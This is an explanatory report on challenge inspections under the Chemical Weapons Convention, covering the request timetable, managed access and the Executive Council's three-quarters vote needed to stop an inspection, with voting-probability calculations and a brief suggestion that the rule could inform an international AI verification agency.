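# Challenge Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Executive Council's Power to Stop Them

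## What the Chemical Weapons Convention does and who runs it

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members, called states parties. Four members of the United Nations have not joined. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty, and every state party belongs to it. Any state party has the right to demand a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors visit a suspect place in another state party at short notice.

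### What the treaty bans

Poison gas was illegal in war long before 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade states to use it, but they could still make it and store it, and many joined with reservations that let them answer a gas attack in kind. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, concludes that the reservations largely turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first. (Trapp, a chemist, advised the negotiators of the CWC and then spent 13 years in senior posts at the OPCW.)

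The CWC bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. It also sets deadlines for destroying existing stocks and eliminating the factories that made them, and international inspectors check the work. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that states had declared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon, including one not yet invented, unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that use. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals because water works and factories need it in bulk, but an army that drops a cylinder of it on a town has used a chemical weapon. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and chemical companies now use it to make many common pesticides.

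This makes the treaty hard to police. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and check the amounts against records. Trapp explains that this is seldom possible with chemicals, because the same substances and equipment have so many lawful uses. Outside the declared weapons stocks and the specialised plants that produced them, inspectors have to rely on risk assessments and spot checks.

### The Conference, the Council and the Secretariat

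The Conference of the States Parties includes every member state, each with one vote, and normally meets once a year. It elects the Executive Council and appoints the OPCW's head, the Director-General. It can also impose the heaviest penalties. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the Conference can suspend the rights of a state that breaks the treaty, if the Council recommends it, and can call on other members to take collective measures. The worst cases go to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. In June 2018 it voted by 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights.

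The Executive Council (the Council) has 41 member states and handles the organisation's business between those yearly meetings. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, ten seats go to Western Europe and others (a group that includes the United States), nine each to Africa and Asia, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Eastern Europe, while one rotates between Asia and Latin America. Members serve two-year terms. The Council supervises the staff, prepares the budget and considers any suspicion that a state has broken the treaty. It can ask that state to correct the problem by a set date and, if the state does not, recommend penalties to the Conference. Recent practice suggests that it can also lift penalties. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* describes how the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, nineteen months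 after the fall of the Assad government.

No state has a permanent seat on the Council. Russia lost its seat in late 2023, when the Conference elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania by secret ballot, according to the FDD (2024), a Washington think tank. Sudan is the latest state to lose its seat. It has been a member while the Council examines allegations that the Sudanese army used chlorine and other chemical weapons in the country's civil war. According to Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, the Conference left Sudan out of the African group it approved on 24 November 2026 for the term that starts in May 2027.

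The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, including those absent. It hardly ever voted in its first fifteen years or so. Trapp writes that the habit of deciding by consensus kept the members together, but also led the Council to delay or avoid decisions when they couldn't agree. The war in Syria ended that unity, and in recent years the Council has often split along political lines.

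The Technical Secretariat, led by the Director-General, is the OPCW's staff, including its inspectors. It receives states' declarations about their chemical industries and any weapons, and it carries out inspections. Its inspectors establish facts, such as which chemicals are at a site, what the records contain, and whether a sample contains a nerve agent. Deciding whether those facts amount to a breach of the treaty is a political judgement, and the treaty is vague about who makes it. During the negotiations, some delegations insisted that each government would decide for itself, while others expected the Council to rule. Trapp infers that the Council has the power to rule, partly because it can decide by majority and partly because the treaty requires it to consider, after every challenge inspection, whether a breach has occurred.

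### Three kinds of inspection

Nearly all of the OPCW's inspections are routine. A state declares its relevant sites, and inspectors visit to check that each site matches the declaration. At former weapons depots, inspectors counted munitions and watched their destruction. At commercial chemical plants, they check what the plant produces and in what amounts, and look for signs of weapons production. They walk through the buildings, read records, interview staff and may take samples. According to Trapp's figures, the Secretariat had supported more than 7,000 inspections by 2019.

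A state party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has the right to request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of violating the treaty. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows the request to cover "any facility or location" in the other state's territory, or anywhere else under that state's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the site has been declared. The requesting state must provide the information behind its concern, and the inspection may serve only to resolve a question about compliance.

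An investigation of alleged use begins after a reported attack, or the threat of one. Inspectors go to the scene, to hospitals and to refugee camps to find out whether someone used a chemical weapon and, if possible, where the weapon came from. A state that has suffered or fears an attack can start an investigation by asking the OPCW for help. A state can also start one by accusing another state and requesting a challenge inspection, which then follows separate rules written for cases of use.

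The Secretariat also makes visits outside these procedures, such as technical assistance visits, when the government concerned invites it. These visits can yield good evidence, but a government with something to hide does not have to invite the Secretariat.

### Why declared sites are not enough

Routine inspections can catch a state that lies about a site it has declared, but not one that leaves a site off its list. A government that wanted to make a weapon in secret would be unlikely to use a building that OPCW inspectors already visit. Many sites are also left off lawfully, because states only have to declare those that exceed certain quantities. For chemicals such as phosgene, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year, so a plant that makes less than that has nothing to report.

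Syria shows how much a declaration can leave out. It joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of Western military strikes after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and international teams then removed and destroyed the stockpile it declared. The Secretariat kept reporting that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, and the OPCW (2026) repeated this in March 2026. By then a new government was letting inspectors in. In January 2026 they visited a military base that held undeclared items, and the Director-General's report for the OPCW (2026) noted that some of these might count as chemical weapons. Twelve years of work on Syria's declarations had still not uncovered all its weapons. In May, a team searching undeclared locations found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

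The finds are good evidence that checking declared sites misses things. They are much weaker evidence that a challenge inspection would have succeeded under the old government, because the inspectors had the new authorities' help in reaching them.

The right to inspect anywhere covers air bases, weapons laboratories and the plants of commercial rivals. A hostile government could use it to spy on or harass another state. The treaty therefore lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by negotiating limits on what inspectors see (managed access). It also gives the Council a short time to stop a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

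### The rule for stopping an inspection

Any state party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in any other state party. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within twelve hours of receiving the request.

This is a red-light filter, in which an action goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Under a green-light filter, an action goes ahead only if enough members vote to approve it. Suppose that twelve households share a courtyard and one of them wants to hold a party there. Five households support the idea, four object and three don't reply. If forbidding the party takes three-quarters of the households, the four objectors are five votes short and the party happens. If approving it takes a majority, the five supporters are two votes short and there is no party. The households' opinions are the same in both cases, but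 under the red-light filter everyone who is absent, undecided or unwilling to take sides in effect helps the action go ahead.

Under a reverse-majority rule, a proposal goes ahead unless a majority votes to block it. The Council's ordinary business requires the support of two-thirds of its members, but the Convention uses a reverse-majority rule for challenge inspections. A suspected state that wants to stop one therefore has to win the support of a very large number of members overnight.

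The red-light filter might interest designers of an AI agency, meaning a proposed international body that would verify or enforce an agreement on advanced AI. They face a similar problem, because a state could run a forbidden project at an undeclared site and its allies on a governing council could withhold approval for an inspection. A red-light filter would let the agency act without that approval while still allowing members to stop an abusive request.

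### A rule without a record

No state is known to have used the procedure. In July 2025 the Director-General told the Council that no state party had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since 1997 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). States had instead asked for other kinds of mission, which the Secretariat had carried out in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Governments do use the milder parts of Article IX. In March 2026 France submitted a joint clarification request, a formal question about compliance that the state concerned must answer within ten days (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

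The Council has never had to decide whether to stop a challenge inspection, so there is no direct evidence of how the rule works. Nobody knows how often requests would be abusive, how members would vote with half a day to consult their capitals, or whether an accused government would let inspectors in. The lack of requests could mean that the threat of a challenge has kept states in compliance, or that governments consider the procedure too dangerous to use.

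The remaining evidence is indirect and uneven in quality. The treaty text is the firmest evidence, but it establishes only what states may do. The negotiating record shows which abuses the drafters feared and what they gave up to prevent them, though they were guessing about a world that has since changed a good deal. Trial inspections and exercises test the practical side. In May 2025, for instance, thirteen inspectors practised challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use in Slovakia with live chemical agents. However, such exercises have no hostile host and cannot reproduce the politics of a real accusation.

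The better evidence about the politics comes from disputes where a state believed that another had broken the treaty and could have demanded an inspection, but did something else. These decisions had real stakes, but governments rarely publish their reasons, and several explanations usually fit the same choice. Other treaties and organisations have similar rules, some of which have been used, but comparisons are difficult because members may vote quite differently on matters less sensitive than a search of a military site.

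## From request to final report: the treaty's rules for a challenge inspection

Two equally binding parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention contain the rules for a challenge inspection. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out what each state may demand and must accept. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contains the timetable and the inspectors' working rules. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains both paragraph by paragraph, though other member states are free to interpret them differently.

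Suppose one state suspects another of making a nerve agent in an undeclared pesticide factory, and its request for a challenge inspection reaches the OPCW in The Hague at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

### The request

Article IX encourages states to talk "whenever possible", but a state can demand an inspection without first raising its suspicion with the other government. Before filing, it can ask the Director-General whether the Secretariat could act at once. Asking doesn't reveal the target, so if no team is free, the state can delay its request, which is safer than filing it and risking a leak during the wait.

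The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request specifies the state to be inspected, the point of entry (the airport or other place where the inspectors will arrive), the size and type of the site, and an observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also describe the suspected breach, identify the treaty provisions at stake and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

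The treaty sets no standard of proof for a request. In May 1997 the Conference adopted official forms, the OPCW's *Notification Formats in Challenge Inspection* (1997), which list optional details a state could include, such as the chemicals or munitions it suspects, the period in question, and any chemical traces coming from the site. The U.S. government reads the word "appropriate" as permission to leave out sensitive intelligence. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that the experts at a 2002 workshop in Washington, who worked through a fictional inspection from start to finish, also thought a request could rest on evidence that was well short of conclusive.

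This low bar lets a government use the right when its evidence comes from spies or intercepted calls. It may also leave the Council with very little information when it considers whether a request is abusive. The request does not even have to give the location of the site.

### The Director-General's check and the Council's twelve hours

The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request and must immediately check that it contains everything on the list. The official reply has two boxes, one for a complete request and one for an incomplete one. If anything is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state supply it. Nothing in Article IX lets the Director-General reject a complete request because the evidence seems weak.

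Preparations start as soon as the request is complete, without waiting for the Council. The Director-General picks a team from inspectors already designated for this work, excluding nationals of the two states involved. A state can object to individual inspectors when the Secretariat first proposes them for the list but, as the U.S. government points out, can't remove names once an inspection is on its way. The Director-General also writes the team's mandate, which turns the request into working instructions and must conform to it.

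Meanwhile, the Council has twelve hours to decide whether to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. Article IX explains scope, and a request to look for nuclear warheads, for example, would fall outside it. The word "clearly" suggests that an inspection should go ahead when it is doubtful whether the request is within scope.

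Article IX doesn't define "frivolous" or "abusive". A frivolous request presumably has no serious suspicion behind it, and an abusive one has some other purpose, such as spying or harassment. Members would have to agree on what the words mean and apply them within the same twelve hours. The treaty does not list an unconvincing case among the grounds for stopping an inspection, so it gives a member who merely doubts the accusation no reason to vote against the inspection.

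The Council's discussions are not allowed to delay the inspection, so the Secretariat books flights and packs equipment while the members talk. The Council keeps the case under consideration until the inspection process ends, but the Chemical Weapons Convention gives it no later opportunity to call the team back.

### Can the twelve hours run out before the Council knows the site?

The Council's power to stop an inspection can end before the requesting state has to reveal the location. In the invented case, the Council receives the request at 8 a.m. on Monday, so it can stop the inspection only until 8 p.m. that day. The requesting state only has to reveal the location in time for the Director-General to pass it on twelve hours before the team's planned arrival. If the team is due at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, that deadline is 8 p.m. on Tuesday, 24 hours after the Council's power ended.

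The requesting state can lawfully keep the site secret throughout the voting period whenever the team is due more than 24 hours after the request. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no deadline for the team's arrival and requires only that the team arrive in the minimum time possible.

The treaty's wording suggests that the Council has "received the inspection request" even if it doesn't yet have the location, though a state that disliked this result might argue otherwise. Part X lists what a request must contain, and the location isn't on the list. The OPCW forms put the request and the location in separate documents, and the Director-General forwards the location to the Council separately. When the Conference adopted the forms, it also recorded that the Director-General's deadlines for handling the request do not affect the Council's twelve hours, so a slow check of the request's form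 shouldn't give the Council extra time. If the first version of a request is incomplete and the missing item arrives hours later, it is less certain which version starts the twelve hours.

The fictional case in Tucker follows the same sequence. The United States delivers its request at 7:45 a.m. on 1 July, the Council meets at 1 p.m., and its time to vote expires at 7:45 p.m. The United States sends the location at 3:45 the next morning, eight hours after that deadline. An American defence official wrote the scenario and a British foreign ministry official reviewed it. Both worked on the treaty and evidently saw nothing unusual in the timing, though this doesn't settle the law.

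The U.S. government explains that disclosing the location late reduces the chance of the inspected state learning which site to clear. A suspected state with a seat on the Council sees the request immediately, even though its formal notice may come days later, and the workshop participants thought that a state without a seat would soon hear of it. Any location given to the Council in time for a vote would probably reach the suspected state too. The secrecy is less useful against a government with only one illegal site, because that government already knows where the inspectors are going.

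The drawback is that the Council may have to judge the accusation without being able to judge the choice of site. "A military research centre covering two square kilometres" could be a nerve agent laboratory or the place where a rival designs its aircraft, and the request could read the same in both cases. Members could spot an obviously absurd request, but they would find it much harder to spot espionage behind a plausible suspicion. Protection against espionage therefore has to come mainly from the limits on what inspectors see and from the review afterwards.

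### From the point of entry to the gate

The inspected state receives formal notice at least twelve hours before the team arrives. The notice gives the location, the inspectors' names and their means of travel. The state has no right to refuse the inspection. The U.S. government contrasts this with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which lets a state decline a challenge inspection.

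The two sides must then agree on the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The requesting state proposes the first line, which must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. Otherwise, a state could gain access to a building by drawing the line along its walls. The inspected state can accept this line or propose another, which must enclose the whole requested area and should stay close to it. If the inspectors object, they negotiate with the inspected state, but if they haven't agreed after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's line becomes final.

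If the inspectors lose the argument over the perimeter, the inspected state must still give them access inside the original line. But a wider perimeter keeps them further from sensitive buildings while they wait, and Tucker notes that it also adds places to hide things taken from the suspected buildings.

The table gives the latest lawful time for each step in the invented case, with every clock set to the same time zone.

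| Latest time | Hours after arrival | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | | The request reaches the Council and the Director-General |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | | The Council's power to stop the inspection ends |
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | 12 before | The Council and the inspected state learn the location |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | 0 | The team arrives at the point of entry |
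| Wednesday, 8 p.m. | 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | 36 | The team reaches the site and takes over the watch on the exits |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | 108 | Negotiation at the site ends after 72 hours, and the team gets access |
| The next Thursday, 8 a.m. | 192 | The inspection ends after 84 hours |

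Up to five days can pass between the formal notice and access to the site. Part X requires access "as soon as possible" and sets an outer limit of 108 hours. A state with nothing to hide could move much faster, but in practice an inspected state might well take all the time available. Tucker records that the US Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right, and that others disputed this.

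The limits are much tighter for most sites that a state has declared. If the pesticide factory had been a declared plant handling chemicals on the treaty's lists, its declared boundary would normally have served as the perimeter. The team would have reached it by 8 a.m. on Thursday and, after a briefing of no more than three hours, gone in by 11 a.m. The U.S. government explains that the drafters wanted a challenge inspection of such a plant to come with no more warning than a routine one. At declared sites for developing chemical weapons, the state and the team have twelve hours to negotiate at the perimeter, so the team enters within 36 hours of arrival. The slower timetable for undeclared sites also covers chemical plants declared only because of the quantity of unlisted organic chemicals they make, as well as the grounds around a declared plant.

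With the minimum notice, the inspected state has 24 hours to start recording what leaves the site, and 48 hours before the inspectors see the gates themselves. It can record the traffic by keeping a log or filming the exits, and it doesn't have to stop anyone. Tucker reports that the OPCW regarded this self-monitoring as "utterly lacking in credibility".

Once the inspectors arrive, they log and film the exits themselves. They can also inspect departing vehicles, within limits they negotiate with the hosts, but they may not search people or private cars. Someone could therefore carry documents out in a briefcase. A contaminated reactor or a store of filled shells would be far harder to remove, so the delay probably matters more for records and small laboratories than for a factory. The inspectors can also take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band 50 metres wide outside the perimeter,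 and they can start this sampling days before they get inside.

The inspectors' arrival could be delayed. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 states parties had not designated any points of entry, according to the OPCW, and 20 had supplied no usable visa information for inspectors. The Secretariat also depends on commercial flights or borrowed aircraft. These problems don't shorten the inspection, because the time limits in Part X start only when the team lands, but each day of delay is another day in which news of the request could reach the site.

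### Managed access

The inspected state must give the inspectors access within the perimeter, but they aren't entitled to enter every building, and the state negotiates with them over how much they see in each place. On the U.S. government's reading, they also need the state's agreement to take samples, interview staff, photograph equipment or read records there, although the general rules for inspections give them the right to do all of these. At declared plants with a standing inspection agreement, however, the team gets at least the access that the agreement allows.

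Part X lists measures that the inspected state may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays with shrouds, and log off computers. It can restrict the analysis of samples to whether a chemical on the treaty's lists is present. It can also have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random, or rooms within a sensitive building, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The list is open-ended, so the state may propose other measures.

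Some of these protections could also hide a violation. In the workshop scenario Tucker describes, the hosts let the inspectors choose five of a laboratory's fifteen rooms at random. All five are empty except for their fume hoods. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area, but the hosts refuse entry because it was not among the rooms drawn. If the evidence is in one room out of fifteen, a random draw of five has only a one-in-three chance of finding it. Random selection makes more sense for identical storage bunkers. Several participants thought the inspectors should have walked through the whole laboratory first, with the doors open, and then chosen their five rooms.

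The restriction on sample analysis has a similar weakness. A test that reports only listed chemicals would miss a new agent, which the treaty also bans. The inspectors would have to send such a sample to an outside laboratory, and they would again need the hosts' agreement to do so.

In return, the inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitution's rules on property and searches. In the United States, for instance, officials would need a warrant if the owner of a private factory refused entry. A state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in another way. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use security or constitutional law to hide a breach of the treaty.

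The U.S. government adds that the inspected state doesn't have to explain why it is protecting something, and that it must try to demonstrate compliance but doesn't have to succeed. A government hiding a nerve agent could therefore refuse access to a room in the same words as one protecting a missile design. Inspectors would have to judge the refusal largely by the alternatives the government offered. An honest government can usually find some way to show that a covered machine is not a chemical reactor, and if a government rejects every suggestion, the inspectors can report that.

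### The observer and the 84 hours

The requesting state may send an observer, who can be a citizen of a third country. The inspected state can refuse the observer but is normally expected to accept, and the final report records any refusal. The observer travels to the perimeter, stays in touch with the requesting state's embassy, and can make recommendations that the team is free to ignore. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings, but the inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees. Tucker suggests that the observer can also privately give the team details that the requesting state did not want to put in a document sent to 41 governments.

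The inspection may last up to 84 consecutive hours, including nights, and can be extended only if the inspected state agrees. The team should begin with the least intrusive methods that will work and go further only as necessary. At the time of the workshop, the Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse no more than about five to seven samples on site in that period. The inspectors need to know quite precisely what they are looking for, so the requesting state's reluctance to share intelligence is a practical handicap as well as a legal one.

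### The report and the second check on abuse

The team sends a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to base, and both states and the Council receive it promptly. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can ask the Secretariat to withhold confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons, but the Secretariat decides whether to do so. The final report goes to every state party within 30 days of the end of the inspection. It covers what the team found and how much access and cooperation it received. The record of access and cooperation matters because the workshop participants expected a guilty state to keep inspectors away from a store of weapons and accept the criticism rather than be caught.

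The Council then reviews the report and addresses any concern about whether a breach occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. The U.S. government, which had wanted each state to judge for itself, insists that "addressing" a concern does not mean deciding it. Trapp reads the same paragraph as supporting the Council's power to rule on such concerns. Under either reading, the Council keeps its ordinary powers to ask for a correction and recommend measures to the Conference.

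The treaty therefore provides two checks on abuse. The Executive Council can vote beforehand to stop an improper inspection, but its members have half a day to decide, with no findings and perhaps no location. The review afterwards comes too late to keep the inspectors out, but the members then have the full report, and both states may take part. Tucker gives the majority needed to find a request frivolous or abusive at that stage as two-thirds, lower than the three-quarters needed to stop an inspection. To help the members judge, the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Illustrative List of Objective Indicators to Facilitate the Executive Council* (1997).

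The only specific penalty that the Chemical Weapons Convention mentions for abuse is financial. The Council must examine whether the requesting state should pay any of the inspection's costs. A rich government that wanted to spy could easily afford them, although a formal finding of abuse might embarrass it and would make its next request harder to defend.

An honest government could worry instead about being penalized for a mistaken request. In the workshop scenario, the inspected state's deputy foreign minister argues that the request was abusive because the inspectors found no credible evidence, and that the United States should pay for lost profits and bad publicity. Article IX doesn't support that reasoning. It requires a state to refrain from unfounded requests, but a well-founded suspicion can still turn out to be mistaken.

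## How many votes it takes to stop an inspection

It takes 31 votes on the Executive Council to stop a challenge inspection. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires three-quarters of "all its members", including any who are absent or abstain, and three-quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75. The requesting and inspected states can't take part, so if both are on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it.

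| Which of the two states sit on the Council | Members who can vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Members needed to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997), members vote by show of hands or by a roll call in which each answers "yes", "no" or "abstention". They vote on whether to stop the inspection, so a "no", an abstention and an absence all have the same effect. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, makes this point in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) and concludes that an inspection would go ahead "almost automatically" once a state had requested it.

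A Council member whose debts to the OPCW equal two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference makes an exception. It still counts towards the 41 members, so the lost vote can also make an inspection harder to stop.

Delay also favours the inspection. The Council must meet within the twelve hours, and a delegate who is still waiting for instructions when they run out has in effect let the inspection proceed. Slow replies from capitals could therefore save an inspection that 31 members were ready to stop, but long speeches probably wouldn't, because a simple majority of all members, 21, can close a debate.

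### Does "all its members" still mean 41?

The treaty doesn't specify whether the two excluded states count towards the total. If they don't, and both are on the Council, the total is 39 members. Three-quarters of 39 is 29.25, so 30 votes would stop the inspection, and ten members could let it go ahead by not voting to stop it. If only one of the two states is on the Council, the total would be 40, and 30 votes would again be enough.

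The wording favours counting all 41 members. The Council's rules of procedure repeat the phrase "all its members" for this vote and make no adjustment for excluded states. As Trapp notes, the Conference's majorities count only members "present and voting", so the drafters could have used that narrower phrase here but didn't. Asada also describes the threshold as three-quarters of all the Council's members. However, these comments concern members who could vote but don't, so they don't settle how to count a member that the treaty bars from the decision.

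There is a reasonable argument for counting only 39 members. If the two states could vote, the inspected state would presumably vote to stop the inspection and the requesting state would not, so the inspected state would need 30 votes from the other 39 members. Counting only 39 also requires 30 votes, so excluding the two states would change nothing. Counting 41 raises the requirement to 31 of the other 39, because the inspected state loses a vote it would have used to stop the inspection, while the requesting state's not voting still counts against stopping it. A lawyer for the inspected state could call that lopsided, though it fits a rule meant to make inspections hard to stop.

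The difference would matter only if exactly 30 members voted to stop an inspection. The Council's chair would have to announce whether the proposal had passed, and any member could appeal the ruling. Overruling the chair on a point of order takes 21 votes, so the 30 members could impose their own reading. The requesting state could still object that a procedural vote can't change the treaty, and the Director-General might then have to decide whether to send the team.

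### Which regional groups can save an inspection alone

Article VIII divides the Council's seats among five regional groups, taking account of geography, the importance of each region's chemical industry, and political and security interests. The table uses the OPCW's published seat numbers and an assumed threshold of 31 votes in every case.

| Group | Seats | When it can save an inspection without help |
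|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 10 | Both states sit on the Council and at least one is from another group, or only one sits there and is from another group |
| Africa | 9 | Both states sit on the Council and neither is African |
| Asia | 9 | Both states sit on the Council and neither is Asian |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | Never |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | Never |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | Never |

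When Asia holds the rotating seat, it has ten members and the same power as the Western group. Latin America and the Caribbean would have eight members with that seat, still one too few.

Suppose the United States, as a member of the Council, requests an inspection in an African state that also has a seat. The nine remaining Western members alone can keep the inspection from being stopped. If the African state has no seat, it takes ten members. A suspected state is therefore slightly better off outside the Council, because another government holds the seat and can vote to stop the inspection. These numbers also depend on how "all its members" is counted, which is uncertain. If it means 39 in the first case, the nine Western members are one short there too.

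Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, more than any regional group has. Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold 26 seats between them, including the rotating one. Even if all of those governments opposed a request, they would need five more votes from the Western or Eastern European groups. Those two groups together have only 15 seats, so they would need at least 16 votes from other regions to stop a request aimed at one of their own members.

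### The same opinions under two voting rules

The Council's ordinary two-thirds rule requires 28 votes. According to a legal commentary cited by Trapp, the Council can decide by majority because suspected breaches need prompt decisions, which a demand for consensus could block. If challenge inspections needed approval under the two-thirds rule and the requesting and inspected states could not vote, 12 of the other 39 members could defeat a request by not voting.

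According to HSToday, a security news site, the Council adopted by vote a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, after OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used them at Ltamenah in March 2017. At least 28 members must have voted for this divisive decision, but 28 votes would still be three short of the number needed to stop a challenge inspection.

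A simple calculation shows how far apart the two rules are. Take 39 voting members, each with a 60% chance of opposing the inspection, and assume that each decides independently. On average, 23.4 members oppose it, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The probability of exactly k opponents is

C(39, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(39−k)

where C(39, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 39. Adding this up for every k from 31 to 39 gives 0.82%. Under the red-light filter, the inspection therefore goes ahead about 99 times in 100, although most members are usually against it.

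Under the green-light filter, the requesting state needs 28 supporters, and each member has a 40% chance of being one. The same sum with 0.4 and 0.6 swapped, for k from 28 to 39, gives a 0.0058% chance of approval, so the Council would approve about one request in 17,000.

These two rules differ in both their default outcome and the size of the majority they require, so the table also includes two simple-majority rules for comparison. The last column uses a bloc-voting example explained below.

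| Rule | Chance that the inspection goes ahead, independent votes | Chance with regional blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 31 votes to stop it | 99.2% | 82% |
| 21 votes to stop it | 17% | 32% |
| 21 votes to approve it | 5.6% | 32% |
| 28 votes to approve it | 0.006% | 8.7% |

If members vote independently, letting an inspection go ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it, rather than requiring a simple majority to approve it, raises the chance of an inspection from 5.6% to 17%. Requiring 31 votes to stop it raises the chance much further, to 99.2%. If all 39 members vote either for or against the inspection, requiring 31 votes to stop it is the same as requiring nine to approve it.

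The default matters much more when some members don't vote. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of opposing the inspection, but a quarter of the opposing delegates don't receive instructions in time. Each member then has a 60% chance of voting to stop it, and the Council stops the inspection only 0.8% of the time, compared with 62% if every delegate had received instructions. Missing opponents wouldn't affect the outcome under a rule requiring nine approvals. With only a 20% chance of support from each government, that rule would let the inspection go ahead at most 38% of the time, compared with 99% under the red-light filter. The twelve-hour limit and the rule that silence helps the inspection therefore reinforce each other.

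### What changes when members vote in blocs

Lopsided results are much more common than the binomial calculation suggests because governments don't decide independently. They consult allies, coordinate within regional groups and respond to the same evidence, so one good argument or one phone call from a powerful government can change many votes.

In the bloc example, a Western member of the Council requests an inspection in an Asian member, and Asia holds the rotating seat. The other 39 members are nine Western, nine African, nine Asian, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean and five Eastern European. Suppose each group votes as one and has a 60% chance of opposing the inspection. Opposition reaches 31 votes only if all three groups of nine and at least one of the two smaller groups oppose the inspection. The probability is 0.6³ × (1 − 0.4²), or 18%, which is 22 times the figure for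 independent voters. Getting 28 votes in favour requires support from at least four of the five groups, which has a probability of 8.7%.

If all 39 members voted as a single bloc, the inspection would go ahead 40% of the time under either rule. The red-light filter matters most when the Council is divided.

In practice the divisions are more political than regional. Russia and its opponents now compete for Eastern Europe's seats. Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine beat Russia and Armenia for the term that began in May 2026, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. Russia lost again in November 2026, to Poland and Estonia, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026). From May 2027, Ukraine and four NATO members will hold all five of the group's seats.

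Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, also reports that Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests will hold more than a third of the Council's seats, which means at least 14. The envoy has an obvious interest in portraying the Council as captured, and even close allies sometimes disagree. But the number is plausible, since the Western and Eastern European groups have 15 seats together. Fourteen members who vote alike could keep the Council from stopping any inspection requested by one of them, and could block any ordinary decision by withholding their votes.

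The same bloc could not, on its own, block a Russian request to inspect one of its members. Russia can make such a request without a seat on the Council. If the inspected state were one of the 14, the other 13 would need 18 more votes from the remaining 27 members, and the inspection would go ahead if ten of those 27 abstained.

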